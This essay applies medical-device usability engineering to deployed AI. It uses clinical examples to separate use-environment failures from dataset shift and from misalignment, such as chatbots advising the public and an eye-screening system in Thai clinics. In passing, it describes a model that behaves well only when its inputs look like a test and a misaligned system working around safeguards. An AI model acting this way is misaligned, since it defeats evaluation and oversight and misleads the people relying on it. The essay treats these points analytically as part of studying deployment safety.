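# When AI systems fail because of where and how they are used: lessons from medical device usability engineering

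## What medical device makers mean by use error and use environment

Usability engineering means designing a product around what its users can perceive, understand and do in the place where they work. Medical device makers follow a written procedure for it, because a device that works properly can still injure a patient when someone uses it in a way the designers did not foresee. AI systems can fail in the same way. An organisation may deploy a model that passes every accuracy test and still get a result it did not want, because of conditions in the ward or office, or because of the account settings.

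Suppose a hospital buys a program that monitors patients' vital signs and sends an alert to a tablet when someone is getting worse. The maker tested it on a day ward, where a nurse carried the tablet. This hospital also uses it at night, when one nurse covers two wards and leaves the tablet charging at a desk, with the sound off so patients can sleep. At three in the morning, a patient's blood pressure falls. The patient resembles those in the training data, the prediction is correct, and the alert goes out within seconds, as designed. Nobody sees it for forty minutes, and the patient suffers lasting harm.

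### The basic terms

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a Geneva organisation in which national committees agree on technical standards, wrote the definitions that most of the field uses. They appear in *Medical devices* (2015), a standard that practitioners call IEC 62366-1. It defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that "leads to a different result than that intended by the manufacturer" or than the user expected. This includes failing to finish a task and errors the user never notices, but not malfunctions of the device. Users are all the people who operate or handle the device, including cleaners and repair staff as well as nurses and patients.

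The missed alert is a use error in this sense. *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits*, a South Korean test of three kits with 303 participants, gives the simpler example of someone pushing a swab further into the nose than the instructions say to. The researchers recorded a "close call" when a participant narrowly avoided an error without help, and a "difficulty" when a participant hesitated but made no error.

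The IEC defines use environment as the actual conditions and setting in which people use the device. Its examples include lighting, noise, temperature, location, hygiene rules and frequency of use. The IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) added social conditions: whether people work alone or in a team, how chaotic the place is, how much stress they are under and how long their shifts last. A night ward differs from a day ward mainly in these social conditions. For software, the use environment also has to include the network, the other programs on the machine and the permissions an administrator has granted. A use-environment mismatch exists when conditions in the field differ from those the designers assumed. It can arise without dataset shift, which is a change in the statistics of the data the model receives.

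The IEC counts every means by which user and device interact as part of the user interface, including manuals. The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also named packaging, training and the logic of alarms in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). For the hospital's program, the interface is the tablet, its sound, the rule that triggers an alert and any training the nurses received. AI engineers use the term "scaffolding" for everything they build around a model in a product, such as prompts, memory, retrieval and tools. The parts of this scaffolding that shape what a user sees and can do belong to the user interface.

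Normal use is operation according to the instructions or, where a device has none, according to generally accepted practice. It includes routine inspection, adjustment and standby. The IEC divides normal use into correct use and use error. Abnormal use is a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker cannot reasonably prevent by any further change to the user interface. The IEC's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The maker uses the usability engineering process to assess and reduce the risks of normal use, but can use it only to identify abnormal use. In both cases, the maker remains responsible for controls outside the user interface.

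The boundary between use error and abnormal use is hard to draw in practice. Suppose the nurse muted the tablet, knowing that the manual forbids it, because false alerts were waking the ward every night. Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, discuss a similar case, in which a clinician sets an alarm's thresholds too wide to escape spurious alarms. The IEC suggests interviewing users after a test to learn whether they understood the appropriate use and consciously chose otherwise. By that criterion the clinician's choice looks abnormal, and the usability work no longer covers the risk. Strigini and Gadala want it kept in, since a lower rate of false alarms might have removed the reason for the choice. The definition supports them, because an act is abnormal only if the maker has run out of reasonable ways to prevent it through the interface.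 But a maker in a hurry may overlook that condition and treat any conscious choice as abnormal use.

In this field, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after the safeguards are in place. If the hospital also gives the night nurse a pager, some risk remains because the nurse may be busy with another emergency when it buzzes. According to *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*, the maker repeats the risk analysis until it considers the residual risk acceptable.

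### Result, intention and alignment

The IEC defines use error by the gap between what happened and what someone intended or expected, rather than by a list of forbidden actions. This connects use error to alignment, a term AI researchers use in several ways. Here it means that a system does what its operator intends. The operator is the organisation or person that deploys the system and whose purposes it should serve. The alert program's operator is the hospital, which wanted a nurse at the bedside within minutes and did not get one.

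The IEC definition of use error fits AI systems imperfectly because it mentions only the manufacturer's intention and the user's expectation. It leaves out the operator, although the IEC has a similar term, "responsible organization", for the body accountable for a device's use and maintenance. This rarely matters in a hospital, where the manufacturer, hospital and nurse all want the same thing from an alert. But with a general-purpose assistant, the company that built the model, the firm that deploys it and the employee who types the request can each want something different.

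Under the FDA's 2016 definition, a use error requires a result that the user did not expect and that caused harm or could have. Under the IEC's definition, it is enough that the result differs from what the maker intended. Suppose an employee tells an assistant to clear out a shared folder and is pleased with the outcome, but the firm needed some of the files. The FDA's definition would not cover this case, because the user expected the result. The IEC's would, provided the maker intended something else. A definition for AI deployments should start from the IEC's version and add the operator's intention.

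### Why "user error" became "use error"

When something went wrong with a device that had performed as intended, people used to blame the user. *Human factors engineering for medical devices* (Pelayo, Marcilly and Bellandi, 2021) describes the usual accusations, that the user lacked training, was inattentive or had not read the instructions. It cites the death of Denise Melanson, a Canadian patient, after a nurse programmed an infusion pump to deliver a drug over four hours instead of four days. Calling this a "user error" ends the inquiry with the nurse, while the term "use error" allows investigators to ask about the pump's display, the wording of the order and the checks on the ward.

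European regulators adopted the newer term, which Pelayo and her colleagues connect to a wider shift toward seeing errors as consequences of a failure somewhere in the work system. The FDA had similarly told manufacturers, in a primer on device design, that errors in use are often due at least in part to the interface. But British safety investigators object, in HSIB's *The importance of equipment design in patient safety*, that incident reports in the National Health Service often still attribute such events to "human error", which does nothing to prevent the next one.

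Strigini and Gadala agree that blaming users is bad for design, but they think the standards have shifted the blame to the interface designer and so overlook other causes of error. The IEC defines usability as a "characteristic of the user interface". In one example from its guidance, a user disregards a warning symbol and lets a portable device run out of battery, which the guidance attributes to the symbol not attracting enough attention. Strigini and Gadala suggest that earlier warnings may instead have taught the user to ignore the symbol, in which case a more insistent one could make matters worse. They have the same worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, which develops over months of experience with a device.

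This criticism applies especially to AI products, where the model's accuracy and the user's growing trust in it may matter more than the layout of a screen. But it is a criticism of emphasis, because the definitions cover more than the interface, while most of the ready-made remedies are for interfaces. The IEC traces use errors to mismatches between the user, the interface, the task and the use environment. Two of the six sources of use-related hazards in the FDA's 2016 guidance directly concern the environment, which may affect the device in a way the user does not recognise, or may impair what the user can perceive, think or physically do.

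### Where the rules come from

The FDA issued guidance on the safe use of devices in July 2000, and the IEC published the first edition of IEC 62366, *Medical devices*, in 2007. That edition excluded clinical decision-making about the use of a device from its scope. The 2015 edition has no such exclusion, which matters for software whose sole purpose is to inform a clinician's decision.

In 2015 the IEC replaced the 2007 text with a two-part standard. IEC 62366-1 contains the requirements. The IEC's *Medical devices — Part 2* (2016), or IEC TR 62366-2, contains guidance and tutorials but no requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a revision under way will align it with the 2020 amendment to Part 1. That amendment corrected 22 inaccuracies but did not fundamentally change the procedure. The IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) combines the 2015 text and the amendment in one edition.

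IEC 62366-1 depends on a second standard, ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. ISO 14971 applies to risks from use as well as risks from electrical faults, sharp edges and toxic materials. Makers follow the usability procedure in IEC 62366-1 to find and reduce the risks from use, and they identify hazards as part of the ISO 14971 risk analysis. In the European Union, a maker must carry out a usability engineering process to obtain the CE mark, which it needs to sell the device there.

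A maker that has followed IEC 62366-1 may presume that its device's usability is acceptable for safety unless objective evidence, which can come from experience after sale, shows otherwise. The standard prescribes a process and sets no universal pass mark, so an AI deployer who adopts it still has to decide how much residual risk to accept.

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is FDA guidance and is not legally binding. Issued on 3 August 2026, it is the first revision of the 2016 version, which replaced a document from 2000. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, compared the 2016 and 2026 versions and found new definitions of use environment, normal use, residual risk, harm, serious harm, serious injury and use-related risk analysis. The 2016 version had discussed use environments at length without defining the term. A use-related risk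 analysis is a table in which the maker lists each user task with its possible use errors, the harm that could follow and the safeguard. The FDA also changed how it describes abnormal use. In 2016 it referred to "violative or reckless use or sabotage", but it now defines abnormal use in relation to normal use, as the IEC does.

None of this changes what the FDA expects of manufacturers. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) calls the revision a clarification and harmonisation, and says the focus on critical tasks remains. A critical task is one that would or could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. The FDA also removed its outline for a usability report and now refers manufacturers to a separate May 2026 guidance on submissions.

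Neither the IEC's standard nor the FDA's guidance is specific to AI, but a proposed Part 3 of IEC 62366 would address devices that use AI and machine learning. BSI's *Medical devices*, the notice of the proposal, describes Part 1 as technology-agnostic and already applicable to these devices. It says Part 3 would give practical recommendations for finding, evaluating and reducing the use-related risks specific to them. Like Part 2, Part 3 would contain no requirements.

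Part 3 is still a draft. ISS's *Medical devices*, the Serbian standards institute's project record, shows that it was approved for registration as a committee draft in June 2025 and gives 25 September 2026 as the date for that draft. DIN's *Medical devices*, the German record, lists a project start of 3 August 2026 under a committee-draft number. Work on the risk standard has moved faster, and ISO (2026) has published ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine-learning devices. It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover the systems that most organisations are now deploying. The proposed scope of Part 3 does not list this exclusion.

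### The procedure in ten steps

IEC 62366-1 sets out its procedure in the order below, though makers may vary the order and repeat steps. Makers carry out formative evaluation during design to find strengths, weaknesses and unforeseen use errors. At the end, they carry out summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, to obtain evidence that people can use the finished interface safely. No step covers the period after sale, which Pelayo and her colleagues regard as a major weakness.

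1. Write the use specification: the intended users, patients, uses and use environments.
2. Identify the features of the user interface that bear on safety, and the use errors they could provoke.
3. Identify known and foreseeable hazards and hazardous situations.
4. Describe the use scenarios that could lead to harm, task by task.
5. Select the scenarios that the summative evaluation will cover.
6. Write the specification of the user interface.
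7. Plan the formative and summative evaluations.
8. Design and build the user interface, with formative evaluation along the way.
9. Carry out the summative evaluation.
10. Apply a separate procedure to any existing interface, or part of one, that lacks adequate usability records.

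## How to tell a use-environment failure from dataset shift and from a misaligned model

After the missed alert, the hospital has to find the cause before it can fix it. The patients on the night ward may differ from those in the training data. The model may be optimized for something the hospital does not want, such as keeping false alerts low by staying silent. Or the model may be working properly, but nobody was near the tablet. The incident report may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common, and retraining the model on more patients would not help if the tablet's sound was off.

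### Dataset shift

In this example, the model's input x is a patient's vital signs over several hours, and the correct label y is whether that patient went on to get worse. The training examples follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of signs and outcome. The cases the model receives in use follow a distribution Q(x, y). Dataset shift means that P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y).

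The joint distribution P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y). In each of the main kinds of dataset shift, one factor of a product changes while the other stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x). For example, a hospital might use a model on very frail patients after it was trained on surgical patients. A given set of vital signs still carries the same risk, but the training data included few readings like those of the frail patients, so the model may estimate their risk badly.

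Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y). In a bad flu season more patients get worse, but those patients look the same as before. Suppose a model was well calibrated on training data in which 2% of patients got worse, and 10% do now. When the model gives a patient a 20% risk, the actual risk is about 58%. An engineer who knows the new rate, Q(y), can correct for this without retraining by multiplying the model's probability for each outcome by Q(y)/P(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one.

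Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Suppose the ward starts giving many patients a drug that slows the heart. A normal pulse is then less reassuring. Reweighting the old data will not fix this, and the hospital cannot detect the change from the inputs alone, so it has to wait for the outcomes.

All of these describe x and y. They leave out who reads the prediction, how soon, and what that person can do about it. On the night ward, the patient resembled the training data and the prediction was right, so monitoring for dataset shift would have found none.

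### Model, scaffolding and context

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), a formula that can account for both the tablet and the nurse. M is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. S is the scaffolding, in which they include the user interface. C is the deployment context, meaning the user population, the task domain and how people oversee the system.

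Their argument borrows the concept of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if it can be determined from the available evidence. They imagine two deployments of one model in a clinic. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything. The weights are identical but the behaviour differs, so an observer cannot predict the behaviour by testing the weights alone. Testing the weights would be enough only if S and C were fixed or made no difference.

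The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much difference S and C make in practice. If they made hardly any, a model's test scores would still be a good guide. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this for scaffolding. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to three models under four system prompts, which are standing instructions that a deployer places before the user's messages. Two coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how much it helped a user check it. On prompts that left out needed information, an instruction to state confidence, assumptions and ways to verify the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 with no special instruction and 0.50 with the same instruction, although its variation was not statistically significant with twelve transcripts per condition. GPT-4o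 stayed at 0.33 under every instruction.

The contrast between the models matters more than the size of any one effect, because if the same instruction greatly changes one model's behavior and has no effect on another's, we can't neatly divide a failure between the model and the scaffolding. But the experiment had no human users, so it is evidence about S and not about C.

For diagnosis, C also needs to be split, because it groups the task domain with the people and so mixes the cases that arrive with the conditions in which someone handles them. A change in the cases is dataset shift, while a change in staffing or workload is a use-environment mismatch.

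### A diagnostic test

To test for a use-environment failure, investigators can keep the model and the cases the same, change the users or the setting, and see whether the outcome changes. The hospital could replay the recorded vital signs of twenty patients to the program in a drill, once on the day ward and once on the night ward, and time how long a nurse takes to reach each bed. If nurses take two minutes by day and forty by night, the data and the model cannot explain the difference, because they were the same both times. To test for dataset shift, the hospital would keep the ward and staffing the same, run the program on records from a different group of patients, and compare its predictions with what happened to those patients.

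Misalignment is harder to isolate. When a model gives bad output on complete, ordinary cases to attentive users, the model is at fault, but it may be incompetent rather than misaligned. A model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test will do worse in the field, and someone who only compared the two settings would wrongly blame the use environment. Investigators can avoid this mistake by keeping logs and checking, at each step, what reached the model, what it returned and what the user then did. If the output was right and nobody acted on it, the model's aims don't explain the failure.

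Random assignment also matters. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 encounters on Symptomate, a public symptom-checking website run by the company Infermedica, where people chose between a structured questionnaire and a conversational interface. Any difference in results could therefore come from the interface or from the kind of person who prefers it.

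Finding no difference in a drill is weaker evidence than finding a large one, because nurses who know about the drill may watch the tablet more closely than on an ordinary night.

### Chatbots and members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment close to this design. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that a person might face in daily life, such as a student suddenly getting a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could cause the symptoms.

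The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. All participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

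| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models and the ten patients were the same throughout, but most of the success disappeared when a member of the public stood between them.

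Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost at the input link, between the patient's situation and the model's reply, and at least 34 more at the output link, between the reply and the user's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what happened at the input link. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model would discuss. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark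 room.

At the output link, the models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad. This result can't fairly be blamed on the users alone, because about two-thirds of the models' suggestions were wrong.

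The division between the two links is approximate. When tested alone, the models received the question about conditions together with the scenario, whereas a user might ask something else, so part of the input loss comes from different questions rather than missing facts. The researchers also added the model-only tests after registering their study plan. The participants were reading about an illness without the pain or fear of having one, which could have made them more or less careful.

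### Who should have asked?

A person with no medical training cannot be expected to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a description a clinician can use. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

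In July 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were tested on four scripted patients. One patient starts with a misspelled message about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, which suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each model saw the same messages with and without a short instruction. The instruction told the model to ask the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving advice, and to correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

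The first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction, and in none with it. Summaries for a clinician appeared in none of the conversations without the instruction and in 10 with it. The model was the same throughout, and its behaviour changed with the scaffolding.

But a scripted patient reveals the decisive fact at a set point, whether or not the model asks for it. The researchers therefore had another language model play the patient in two of the cases and answer only the questions it was asked. Before the patient volunteered the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. The instructed models asked questions first, but not the one that mattered. Hua and colleagues used only four patients and one run per condition, and they present this as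 a demonstration, without estimating how often it happens. It does show that a use-environment failure at the input link can be fixed in the scaffolding or the model, even though it was the user who left something out.

### Why benchmarks and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues also checked whether multiple-choice scores would have predicted their result. They tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing examinations. The models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Across scenarios, the models' scores and the users' scores were largely uncorrelated.

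They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts at choosing a course of action were right or all ten were wrong. The difficulty of a scenario for simulated users only weakly predicted its difficulty for people choosing a course of action, and did not predict it at all for people naming conditions.

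Similar problems appear outside medicine. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI agents performed retail tasks for simulated customers and for real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulation underestimated the agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and it was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

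*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It covers 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, and simulated users with detailed profiles reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments. But a rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores come in the same order, not whether they are at the same level. A developer could reasonably use such a simulator to choose between two assistants and still learn little about how many real users will go wrong with the better one.

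### Newer models and other users

The experiment by Bean and colleagues ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. Better models may help at the input link if they ask better questions. It is less clear that they would help at the output link, where the correct answer was already on the screen.

Even when tested without users, models have improved unevenly on this kind of task. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in newer models. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability,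 shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes this kind of result partly to the format of the test.

Studies with real users have had mixed results. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. None of the conversations met the criteria for stopping that the researchers had fixed beforehand, but in up to six of them a physician put something right or supplied something missing. Because every patient used the chatbot, the study cannot show whether it left them better informed than they would otherwise have been.

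Clinicians who use AI for advice tend to accept wrong suggestions at the output link, where the laypeople in Britain lost correct ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions on questions about skin conditions, without knowing that the researchers had included items on which the model's answer or citations were wrong. Their accuracy rose overall, but they accepted some of the model's errors even though they could read the passages it cited. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where an AI system made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, though follow-up found no patient injured by it.

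Users can also make a system more accurate. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested assistants that retrieve documents before answering, and people working with them were more accurate than the assistants alone. The smaller models gained the most, enough for one with 8 billion parameters to match one with 70 billion. Perhaps people looking something up can see when an answer doesn't address their question and ask again, which is harder for someone who doesn't know what a dangerous headache feels like.

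A larger trial may settle some of this for medical advice. Its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists a target of 6,360 adults in China. Each participant guesses a diagnosis unaided, then tries again with either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Recording the first guess makes it possible to separate what people already knew from what the tool added. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration includes no results.

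### Where the categories overlap

Sivanathan and colleagues sum up the British result: "The knowledge had not changed; the input had." This is dataset shift if x stands for the text that reaches the model, which went from a doctor's complete account to a few hurried lines. If x stands for the patient, though, nothing shifted, because everyone worked from the same ten scenarios.

The meaning of the text changed as well. If a doctor's note about a headache doesn't mention a sudden onset, there probably was none. If a patient's description doesn't mention it, the patient may not have thought of it. The same words therefore go with a higher risk of haemorrhage when a patient writes them, which is concept shift by the definition above. Models seem to adjust poorly to this. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, cutting the history to 20% of its content raised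 the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide from 5.2% to only 13.8%.

Physical conditions can also change the images a model receives, as when nurses in Thai clinics without a dark room took eye photographs too poor for a screening program to grade. A change in workflow can alter a model's inputs too. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE (apparently the 98-patient study) that admitted only people whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. If a clinic adopted the chatbot and dropped that check to save time, sicker patients would reach it, and an administrator's decision would have caused a covariate shift. Even good use changes the data, because a nurse who responds promptly to an alert may prevent the decline that the model predicted, and the record will then show a false alarm.

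A statistical monitor can therefore raise the same warning for a new population and for a badly lit room. To tell them apart, the maker has to ask what caused the change and what would reverse it. If the clinic now serves older patients, the maker needs data on older patients. If the photographs are blurred, retraining may help a little, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never captured. A blind on the window might let the camera capture it. Missing information is easier to recover in conversation, because the model can ask for it. Losses at the output link happen after the model has answered, so they are not confused with dataset shift in this way, but a monitor that checks only the model's inputs will never detect them.

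### Are these alignment failures?

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this misalignment. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner prefers them to oranges is aligned under this definition.

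By that standard, a chatbot that tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room is mistaken or badly informed, and nothing in the British transcripts suggests that it was trying to do harm. Using "misaligned" narrowly helps in practice because people who use one word for both problems may think that a fix for one is progress on the other. A system with the wrong aims may work around safeguards, and may get better at it as it becomes more capable, and a louder alarm or a clearer form would not prevent that.

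Vishwarupe and colleagues take the wider view that alignment in deployment is a property of the whole system and its interaction with users. They distinguish claims about the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions and its deployment, and they want the evidence for a claim to come from the same level as the claim. One advantage of the wider view is that outcomes are easier to observe than what a model is trying to do. It also suits operators, because a health service that offers a chatbot to help people reach the right care has not got what it intended if they stay at home, whatever the model was trying to do.

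The failure to ask questions is hard to classify under either view. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards probable and agreeable text and adds no special penalty for missing a dangerous illness. If they are right, the model lacks an aim that its operator would want it to have, and even someone who holds the narrow view might call that misalignment. The experiment by Hua and colleagues gives this explanation mixed support. One short instruction made the models ask questions before advising, so they were able to ask but didn't by default. But they still missed the question about diabetes, which looks more like a lack of skill.

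Both sides can agree that a model's good score is weak evidence about a deployment, even if they disagree on the word. To show how often people rely on such evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true, and τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Two outside coders rated what each benchmark measures on eight dimensions. None of the eleven scored whether a model's output helps the user check it, the help people lacked at the output link. Only τ-bench received even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches an answer. Five more benchmarks showed the same gaps.

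The audit has limits, some acknowledged in the paper. The auditors chose the benchmarks and drew the eight dimensions from research on human-computer interaction, so researchers from another field might have looked for other things. The scoring was strict. HELM, a broad benchmark suite, received a zero for its measures of explanation, although one coder wanted to give it partial credit. Several of the benchmarks were never meant to measure anything about deployment. The audit also covers only what benchmarks measure, not how well deployed products help their users check an answer.

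Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they treat evidence from a lower level as an upper bound on what a deployment can achieve. The British experiment fits that rule, but the people in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* did better than the model alone, so a model's score can underestimate as well as overestimate how well a deployment will perform.

Companies also study their deployed products directly, through usage logs and trials of competing versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that such data show whether a product meets the deployer's goals, not whether it serves its users. The deployer's goals are the right measure for an operator who wants to know whether a system does what was intended, but logs often record something easier to measure. In the British experiment, counting the conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition would have given a success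 rate of about 69%, twice the rate at which users came away with one.

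## Describing who will use the system, where and for what

A hospital can find a use-environment mismatch only if it knows what conditions the designers assumed. Device makers record these assumptions in the use specification, the first document in the procedure, and later use it to identify hazards, set interface requirements and choose test conditions. A maker that leaves the night ward out of the specification will probably not test the device there.

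### What goes into a use specification

The IEC requires six items, shown here with entries for the hospital's alert program:

1. The medical indication, meaning what the device is for: noticing that a patient is getting worse.
2. The patient population: adults on general wards.
3. The part of the body or type of tissue the device interacts with: none directly, because the program only reads data from other monitors.
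4. The user profile: ward nurses, with their training, workload and working conditions.
5. The use environment: day and night wards, including noise, lighting, staffing and the wireless network.
6. The operating principle, meaning how the device works: a model calculates a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

The user profile needs more than a job title. The IEC gives the example of a device for people with diabetes, who often have poor eyesight and a weak sense of touch. The British regulator's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (MHRA, 2021) adds users' motivation, their computer literacy, how often they use the device, and how much of their training they will have forgotten by the time they use it.

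Buyers can use the document too. The MHRA suggests that organisations commissioning a device check whether the maker's usability file covers their own way of using it. A hospital buying an AI system could ask for the use specification and compare each line with conditions on its own wards.

### Finding out how people work

Designers can learn about working conditions by asking people or by watching them. The MHRA notes that people have difficulty reporting accurately on what they do, and that observers may not understand the reasons for what they see. Surveys reach many people but provide little depth, and incident reports are useful only as background because they were collected for another purpose.

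The FDA describes contextual inquiry as watching typical users work with a similar device already on the market, in the place where they normally use it, and asking them what they did and why. Watching people work can reveal details that an interview elsewhere would miss. For example, a ward manager might say in an office interview that the nurse carries the tablet, but an observer on the ward at three in the morning could find it charging at the desk.

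Interviews can show that a project has misunderstood the work. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) describes a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario that wanted language models to turn therapists' rough notes into formal progress notes. Ten therapists tried Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks, then a smaller model trained on the centre's records for another three. The researchers held 30 interviews with 20 clinicians, half of whom had taken part in the pilot.

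Therapists wrote their notes in very different ways, although the task had looked simple and uniform. Some saw children at the centre with their families, while others worked in schools, where the setting changed quickly and no parent was present. The clinicians also did not blame their paperwork burden on any one kind of document, so even a model that wrote perfect progress notes would have removed only part of it. Kupferschmidt and colleagues attribute the difficulties to this mismatch between the expected task and the therapists' actual work, not to poor writing by the models. The study was small and covered only one centre, but the interviews before the pilot cost little and could have changed what the centre decided to build.

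### Eye screening in eleven Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of these patients every year.

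*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinics worked before they had the AI system. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the answers took another week or two. When an eye looked abnormal, some nurses sent the photograph by instant message instead and usually heard back within days.

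Google's model could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. The nurses hoped to learn from it. Several also hoped it would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

Google's researchers installed the system in eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They visited regularly over eight months to watch the nurses work and interview them. Engineers had trained the model on high-quality scans. To protect its accuracy, they had designed the system to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

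The trial's rules required any patient whose photograph the system could not grade to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a lost day's work and a long journey. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph. They retook or edited images in the hope that the system would accept them, which sometimes only wasted time.

The system also had to upload each photograph for processing, which took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph of each eye, uploading alone would take two to three minutes per patient, or at most 30 patients an hour if the images were sent one at a time. But one nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six o'clock and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

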